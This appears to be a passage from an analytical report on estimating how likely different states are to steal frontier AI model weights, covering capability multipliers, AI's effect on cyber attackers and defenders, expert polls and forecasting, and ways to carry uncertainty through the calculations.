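The OC5 scenario, the closest to model theft, was one of two in which AI reduced the expected harm. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder such a skilled team. But part of the drop is an artefact of their estimates, which often had narrower ranges than the original ones. This cut off the high values and lowered the average. The panel of nine human experts did not estimate this scenario, and a cybersecurity expert checked the simulated estimates only for implausible values. In the scenario it did estimate, the panel predicted much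 larger increases in harm than the simulated estimates showed, in some cases more than ten times as large. The OC5 result is therefore weak evidence that AI gives little help to the strongest states.

Murray and colleagues also found signs of bottlenecks. In their simulated expert estimates for OC4 attacks on large power companies, AI gave no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits until it passed a certain level of capability, after which it helped a lot. If that is right, small differences between models near that level could greatly change how much they help attackers. The 2026 browser test may be an example, since the best American models produced 20 full exploits and Kimi K3 produced none.

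### From a model gap to a capability gap

The AI 2027 scenario translates a gap between models into a gap in hacking ability. Dean defines an AI's "hacking horizon" as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a top team of five people. The AI must also cost no more than the team. These are Dean's projections, from April 2025, for each country's best internal model:

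| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 min | 50 min | 5 h | 24 h | 400 h | 200,000 h |
| China | 6 min | 12 min | 2 h | 10 h | 100 h | 4,000 h |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 50 |

The ratio depends on how fast models improve as well as on how far China lags behind. If the horizon doubles every D months and China is L months behind, then

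ratio = 2^(L/D)

With a six-month lag, the leader's horizon is twice the follower's if horizons double every six months, and eight times the follower's if they double every two months. In the last four months of the projection, the American horizon grows 500-fold, doubling about every two weeks, so even a short lag produces a very large gap. By then the leading American AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1,000, and the leading Chinese AI by a factor of 200.

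A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into a higher chance of theft. In a poll of about ten people that Dean cites, the average respondent thought American AI would need a horizon 23 times as long as Chinese AI's for sabotage to extend the American lead by a month within three months. By that standard, the projected ratio of 2.5 for December 2026 would make little difference, while a ratio of 50 would make a large one. But the poll was tiny and covered sabotage, which is a different task from theft.

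Measured progress is roughly consistent with the projection for December 2026, though the comparison is loose. The projected American horizon of five hours for a team of five equals 25 hours of work. The Last Ones takes one expert about 20 hours, and in July the best American models could already finish it more than half the time. Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a Chinese horizon of two hours for the team, or ten hours of work.

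However, the range is easier than a real target. Dean assumes that real hacking tasks take about five times as long as competition problems because teams waste time on approaches that fail. If the same adjustment applies to The Last Ones, it counts as only four hours of real work, and the American models were well behind the projection in July. The range that AI solved in December had no planted flaw, so it would need a smaller adjustment. Dean was also forecasting the abilities of internal models, which may be better than any that governments have tested.

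AISI put the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, close to the six months or so that Dean expected for China. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a CAISI analysis in which US and Chinese models have both improved since early 2025, but the Chinese models are still behind.

A state that stole a model with exceptional hacking ability could also use it to steal again from the same lab or another one, so its capability multiplier would rise as soon as it had the model running.

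### What AI does for defenders

Labs can use AI too, which makes them harder targets. In the first example, suppose the lab's own AI divides every attacker's odds by four. If AI has multiplied both states' odds by four, the strong state's chance returns to 20% and the weak state's to 5%. If AI has helped the strong state more, its chance is 33%, still above the original 20%, while the weak state's falls to 2.6%. If AI has helped the weak state more, its chance is 9.5%, close to the strong state's 11%.

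AI's clearest benefit to defenders so far is in finding and fixing flaws. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Each fix might close a zero-day that an intelligence service was saving. That would most hurt the states with the largest stockpiles, but they may also be the best at finding replacements.

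Attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, at least for now. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports this view from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, who thinks automated defences will struggle to keep up. Murray and colleagues' estimates leave out defenders' response, so they may overstate the eventual rise in risk.

The average company's experience may be a poor guide to that of a leading AI lab. In 2025 the NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that don't. Labs should be able to keep pace, because they can use their best models for defence before anyone else has them. But they also give AI agents access to sensitive systems, which creates new weaknesses. And AI does much less to help or stop an employee whom a foreign state has recruited, so states that are good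 at human espionage should keep more of their advantage than those that rely on hacking.

### Why a multiplier from 2024 may be out of date

In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* gave separate forecasts for three groups of attackers over the next two years. It forecast that AI would help with deceiving people and stealing passwords, and that the least skilled attackers would gain the most there. For malware and exploits, it gave a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states would benefit, but forecast only a minimal benefit for the next tier, which included other capable states. It forecast that AI would give all three groups little or no help in moving through a network after breaking in. Just over two years later, the AI model Mythos Preview could get through a whole simulated network.

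In its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. No public case has clearly proved that wrong, since people still directed the 2025 espionage campaign and the test ranges lack real defenders. But the test results have made it a much less safe assumption. The NCSC has since published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028.

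An analyst can update an old odds multiplier by multiplying it by the ratio of AI's effects on the two states:

new multiplier = old multiplier × (AI's effect on the strong state's odds / AI's effect on the weak state's odds)

If the old multiplier was 4.75, the examples at the start of this section give new ones of 1.2, 4.75 and 19. An analyst who keeps the old figure assumes that AI has helped both states equally. It would be better to record which models each state could use at the time of the estimate, and to revise the estimate when a state gains or loses access to a much stronger model. The old multiplier should also come from evidence that predates widespread AI use. Otherwise it already includes some of AI's effect, and the formula counts that part twice.

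## How uncertain are the multipliers, and how should the uncertainty be carried through?

An analyst has to guess much of any multiplier, even an up-to-date one, because nobody can observe how often states would succeed in stealing a model. The published figures come from small groups of specialists, whose answers sometimes differ by a factor of ten or more. How an analyst combines those answers can change the result by almost as much.

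### Two polls of security specialists

The AI 2027 forecast draws on anonymous polls at two workshops on AI security. Dean reports that at the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would "most likely" steal a leading model's weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% is the share of people who thought a theft was likely, not the probability of a theft. If those 21 people each put the chance at 55% and the other six at 40%, the group's average would be 52%. If the 21 put it at 95% and the other six stayed at 40%, the average would be 83%. Spread over the five years to 2030, those averages correspond to hazard rates of about 0.14 and 0.35 per year. People who attend a workshop on AI security may worry about theft more than other specialists do. And because the question covered every state and every American company,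 the answers can't be used to compare one state with another.

The second poll, in January 2025, had about ten participants. They gave a 51% chance that at least one of 200 top AI researchers on a US government project would be a foreign spy or a coerced person, even if the government had chosen the researchers to avoid this. For a Chinese government project, the figure was 32%. If every researcher is equally likely to be compromised, the chance for each is about one in 280 on the American project and one in 525 on the Chinese one.

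Dean takes this to mean that China is about 60% more likely to infiltrate an American project than the other way around. The participants' answers don't quite support that, because the question didn't say which country the spy worked for, so a Russian agent on the American project would count too. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The ratio is 1.6 for probabilities, 1.9 for hazard rates and 2.2 for odds.

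A bigger problem is that the two figures involve different attackers and different targets. In the capability-score model, the logarithm of the odds of success equals the attacker's score minus the target's difficulty. For the two projects, those logarithms differ by 0.8 points. Even if China and the United States are the only countries spying on each other's projects, many combinations of skill and difficulty would produce that gap:

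| China's lead over the United States in recruiting spies | Extra difficulty of infiltrating the Chinese project |
|---|---|
| 0.8 points | None |
| None | 0.8 points |
| −1 point (the United States is better) | 1.8 points |

The ratio of 1.6 is therefore not a capability multiplier. To get one, the organisers would have needed to keep the target the same, for example by asking separately about Chinese, Russian and Iranian spies on the American project.

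### Forecasting questions about named states

Public forecasting sites ask people for the probability of future events and score them on the results, so public evidence must be able to settle each question. This applies even to a question such as "Will China steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030?", which seems to avoid the problem with the poll because it names the state and can specify the target. Such questions usually count a theft only if officials or reliable news outlets blame the named state before the deadline. A sensible forecaster therefore predicts public blame, which is much less likely than theft.

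Suppose a state has a 20% chance of stealing the model before the deadline. If it does, there is a 20% chance that the theft becomes public by then, and then a 50% chance that officials name the right state. The correct forecast is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2%, a tenth of the chance of theft. A theft in 2028 that became public in 2032, after the deadline, would count as no theft.

Requiring officials to publicly blame a state lowers the forecast more for some states than for others. If two states each have a 10% chance of stealing the model, but officials would publicly blame the first in 30% of cases and the second in 5%, the correct forecasts are 3% and 0.5%. An analyst who divided the first forecast by the second would wrongly conclude that the first state was six times as capable. The analyst could correct for this by dividing each forecast by the chance of public blame, but would have to guess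 that chance for each state.

Forecasts can differ widely even for events that nobody could hide. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites forecasting platforms whose estimates of the yearly chance of war between the strongest cyber powers range from 0.4% to 4%.

### Asking a panel of experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of drawing numerical estimates, with ranges, from people who know the field. In the SaferAI-led study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in four steps:

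1. Each expert works alone and gives four numbers for every input: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits.
2. The experts discuss their estimates and reasons in an online workshop. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, lead the discussion.
3. Each expert makes a second, final set of estimates alone.
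4. The researchers turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and combine the distributions by simulation.

Asking experts how confident they are in the limits they set for their estimates is meant to make them less overconfident. For this scenario, though, each expert had to supply up to 50 sets of estimates, which took weeks or months of occasional work.

The simulation draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues take all the values in one run from the same expert, which matters a lot for multipliers. Suppose one expert gives the reference state a 40% chance of stealing a model and a second state 4%, while another expert gives both states 4%. Their multipliers for the second state are 0.1 and 1, which average 0.55. Multiplying the reference state's average chance of 22% by 0.55 gives the second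 state a 12% chance, although both experts said 4%. Keeping each expert's answers together gives the correct figure of 4%.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to one of their cybersecurity experts. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was one test with one person, on a subject with much better public data than AI model theft.

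The panel's own answers were less reassuring. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group has reason to be less certain, and so to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the expert's distance from the group's average. It was as high as 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. One expert's estimate was a third of the starting value supplied for an attack without AI, which the expert may have overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

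The method has other limits. Attackers and victims publish little about failed attacks, so experts have little evidence on which to base their estimates. Seeing a finished model may bias those estimates towards its numbers. The model also treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although better odds would probably attract more of them. Murray and colleagues think their method is likely to understate the risk where rare but extreme outcomes matter most, and recommend modelling those outcomes separately.

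### Strong and weaker states in one survey

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI come closer to comparing states. Their study is about worms, malicious programs that spread between computers on their own. The most destructive worms have relied on what Halstead and Righetti call "elite exploits", which work against more than ten million systems, give the attacker at least an administrator's control and don't need the victim to click on anything.

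The researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Respondents got a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates, to avoid influencing the answers. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts replied in the second round, which ran in December 2025 and January 2026.

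The survey grouped attackers by the highest level they could reach on RAND's scale. North Korea and Iran are examples of OC4 states, and the United States, China and Russia of OC5 states. Respondents estimated how likely a state in each group was to be able to develop an elite exploit within a year. They also estimated the chance that at least one state in the group would be willing to launch a data-destroying worm within a year if it could. The table gives the median answers, and the ratios calculated from them:

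| | Researchers | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OC4 state can develop an elite exploit | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| An OC5 state can develop one | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| OC4 probability divided by OC5 probability | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| OC4 odds divided by OC5 odds | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| At least one OC4 state is willing to launch a worm | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| At least one OC5 state is willing to launch a worm | 3% | 35% | 5% |

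Individual experts disagreed even more than the medians show. Some gave OC4 states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50%. Dividing these figures by a 95% chance for OC5 states gives a multiplier on probability anywhere from about 0.01 to more than 0.5. The researchers adjusted their figure of 33% to roughly match the respondents' answers, so it is not an independent estimate.

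To keep the model simple, Halstead and Righetti assume that all states in a group are equally capable. The 33% therefore means a one-in-three chance that North Korea, Iran and the other OC4 states can all develop an elite exploit, and a two-in-three chance that none of them can. A multiplier of 0.35 instead suggests a state that succeeds about a third as often as a stronger one. Under the 33% reading, trying ten times won't help a state in the cases where it can't develop the exploit.

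The groups disagreed even more about willingness. For OC4 states, the highest median is 14 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times for capability. Multiplying capability by willingness gives 1% for the researchers, but 15% for the experts and 13% for the superforecasters, whose differences on the two estimates nearly cancel out. Two groups can therefore agree on the overall risk from a state and still disagree about how skilled it is, so an analyst who wants a capability multiplier has to ask about skill separately.

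None of these figures is a multiplier for model theft. Developing an elite exploit is only one skill a thief might need, and a state that would never release a worm might be willing to steal a model quietly. The sample was small, and the researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on earlier drafts. Respondents couldn't discuss their answers with each other, and nobody will ever be able to score most of the answers because the questions were hypothetical.

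One forecast from the survey already looks doubtful. Asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months, the median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because Mythos is so good at developing exploits.

### Carrying a range through the calculation

Suppose an expert's median estimate of a state's multiplier is 0.3, with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 0.03 and 3. Each limit is a factor of ten from the median, so a lognormal distribution fits the range well. In this distribution, the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve, so the median estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

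The average multiplier takes two steps to calculate:

1. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the standard deviation of the multiplier's logarithm, σ, is 2.30 / 1.645, or 1.40.
2. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2). Here that is 0.3 × e^0.98, or 0.8.

The state's average capability is therefore 0.8 times the reference state's, although the median is 0.3. High values raise the average more than low values reduce it, because a multiplier can't fall below zero. There is also a 19% chance that the state is more capable than the reference state.

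An analyst who uses only the median will usually underestimate the chance of theft. But using the mean can overestimate it, because extra capability adds little when theft is already likely. The best method is to calculate the chance of theft for many multipliers drawn from the distribution and average the results. The table does this for two labs, treating the multiplier as one on hazard rates:

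| Reference state's chance | Second state's chance using the median | Using the mean | Averaged over the whole distribution | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.03% to 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 18% | 1% to 66% |

For the second lab, 18% is the figure to use when a decision needs a single number. It depends partly on multipliers that the expert may not find plausible, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. Multipliers above 10 have only a 0.6% chance but account for 13% of the mean. The analyst should ask the expert whether the state could be ten times as capable as the reference state. If the expert says no, the analyst can cut off the distribution at a lower value and repeat the calculation.

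### Weaknesses that states share

A lab's total risk also depends on whether states tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose five states each have a 20% chance of stealing the lab's model. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Now suppose that all five depend on one hidden weakness, such as a flaw in the software that controls access to the weights. There is a 25% chance that the weakness exists, and if it does, each state has an 80% chance of success. Each state's overall chance is still 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.25 × (1 − 0.2⁵), or 25%.

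| | Five independent states | Five states that need the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's chance of theft | 20% | 20% |
| Average number of states that steal the model | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one does | 67% | 25% |
| Chance that at least three do | 6% | 24% |

The shared weakness makes it less likely that the model is stolen at all, but four times as likely that at least three states get it. A lab that wants to avoid any theft would therefore prefer the shared weakness. A government that could cope with one rival having the model, but not several, might prefer the five independent states.

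Most real cases probably fall between the two. States use different agents and tools, but they all face the same lab, and disagreement about its defences affects the estimates for all of them. If the RAND experts who thought SL3 measures would keep out all attackers were right, all five states would have a poor chance against a lab with those measures.

In a simulation, the analyst can allow for this by drawing the lab's difficulty once per run and using it for every state. Drawing a new difficulty for each state would treat the lab as five different labs. Murray and colleagues similarly recommend adding a shared cause to the model as an event that affects several others. They leave out more advanced methods for linking events whose common cause is unknown.

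### How little silence proves

No theft of a leading model's weights has become public, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an analyst initially thought there was a 30% chance that a lab's model had been stolen by now, and a 20% chance that the public would know about such a theft. Among 1,000 such labs, 300 would have had their models stolen, and 60 of those thefts would be public. Of the 940 labs with no known theft, 240 would still have had their models stolen. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 26%.

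The result depends heavily on how likely a theft is to become known. If that chance were 90%, only 30 of the 730 labs with no known theft would have lost their models, and the estimate would fall to 4%. There is some reason to expect long delays before a theft becomes known. According to Halstead and Righetti, the NSA used an exploit called EternalBlue for at least five years before hackers leaked it in 2017.

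Participants in the January 2025 workshop poll gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole a leading model's weights in 2027. If the government disclosed 40% of the thefts it discovered, the public would have about a 19% chance of hearing about such a theft, close to the figure in the example. Silence would be stronger evidence for an official who would hear about everything the government discovered. After a month without news, that official could lower a 30% estimate of the chance that a theft had occurred to about 19%.

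The lack of a known theft so far is also weak evidence about whether the 21 people who expected a theft before 2030 were right. At the lower hazard rate of 0.14 per year, the chance of a theft in the two years since the poll would have been 25%. If the public hears about one theft in five, the chance of a known theft by now would be only 5%, so most of the 21 should have expected none even if they are right.

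The absence of a known theft can also change how likely one state is to have the model relative to another. Suppose two states each had a 15% chance of having stolen the model by now, but a theft by the less careful state would have a 60% chance of becoming known, compared with 5% for the more careful one. If no theft has become known, the less careful state's chance of having the model falls to 6.6%, while the more careful state's falls only to 14.4%. The more careful state is then more than twice as likely to have it.

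### Do the numbers give false precision?

Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a number can convey more confidence than the evidence justifies, and that people may give it too much weight. Capability multipliers are especially open to this criticism. An expert who gives a multiplier of "0.3, but perhaps 0.03 or 3" shows how little they know, but someone copying the figure into a summary can easily leave out the range.

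Adding detail can make the problem worse. If a model has separate multipliers for every state and route of attack, each input is another choice that readers can't easily check. Halstead and Righetti prefer simple models partly for this reason and partly because errors in many related inputs can reinforce each other. Murray and colleagues warn that when researchers divide an attack into narrow steps, each expert may imagine a different way of carrying them out. The combined estimate may then not match any attack that could really happen.

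Decisions depend on such numbers even if nobody writes them down. Suppose a security measure costs a lab $20 million a year and would prevent a quarter of thefts, and losing the model would cost the lab $1 billion. The measure is worth buying if the yearly chance of theft is above 8%. A lab that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if its risk were lower than that. Calling the risk "significant" doesn't help, because one manager may take that to mean 5% and another 50%.

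Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, they know they need to revise their model. That is a good reason to use numbers for ransomware, which claims many victims every year, but a weaker one for model theft. If an analyst gives a state a 10% chance of stealing a model and no theft becomes known, the estimate could still be far too high or too low. The analyst can test only some of the inputs, for example by counting the break-in attempts the lab detects or by hiring hackers to try to reach the weights.

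The objection is therefore a good reason to present the numbers modestly, but not to omit them. Halstead and Righetti describe their results as order-of-magnitude guides and recommend giving ranges along with a verbal statement of the authors' confidence. For a state's chance of stealing a model, one significant figure and a range are usually enough. A lab can still use an estimate of "about 20%, but anywhere from 1% to 70%", and it avoids the false precision of 18.2%.

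### Finding the input that matters most

A wide range is a problem only if it is too wide to settle a decision. To find out which input causes most of the width, an analyst can move each input from its low value to its high value while holding the others at their middle values. In this example, a state's yearly hazard rate is roughly its attempt rate times the reference state's success chance times the state's multiplier. The middle values give a 1.5% chance of theft.

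| Input | Low | Middle | High | Chance of theft within a year, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.5% to 4.6% |
| Reference state's success chance | 5% | 16% | 50% | 0.5% to 4.6% |
| Capability multiplier | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.15% to 14% |

If this were the only state the lab had to worry about, a high multiplier alone could push the risk above the 8% threshold. The other two inputs would both have to be high to do so.

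To see how the uncertainties combine, the analyst can treat all three ranges as lognormal 90% ranges. Setting every input to its highest value at once would raise the hazard rate to 100 times its middle value, but the inputs are unlikely to be that high together. If they are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up:

σ² = 0.7² + 0.7² + 1.4² = 2.94

That makes σ about 1.7, so the 90% range for the hazard rate runs from a seventeenth of the middle value to 17 times it. The factor of 17 would fall to 13 if we knew the attempt rate exactly, or to 5 if we instead knew the multiplier exactly.

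How much a multiplier's uncertainty matters can depend on the state and the decision. If China is the reference state, its multiplier is 1 by definition, so all the uncertainty about China comes from its attempt rate and success chance. Iran probably tries so rarely that even a large error in its multiplier would barely change a lab's total risk. An analyst estimating that total can therefore spend most of their time on China.

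Murray and colleagues used a more thorough test on their nine cyberattack scenarios. They measured how much the distribution of possible harm changed when they held one of four factors fixed: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success or the damage. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on only one of them would leave most of it in place.

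The input that matters most isn't always the best one to study first, because some inputs are easier to learn about than others. A lab can learn a lot about its own defences within months by paying skilled testers to attack them. Judging a foreign intelligence service's skill may require secret information that only a government has. A government may also be able to tell the lab how often that service has attempted an attack.
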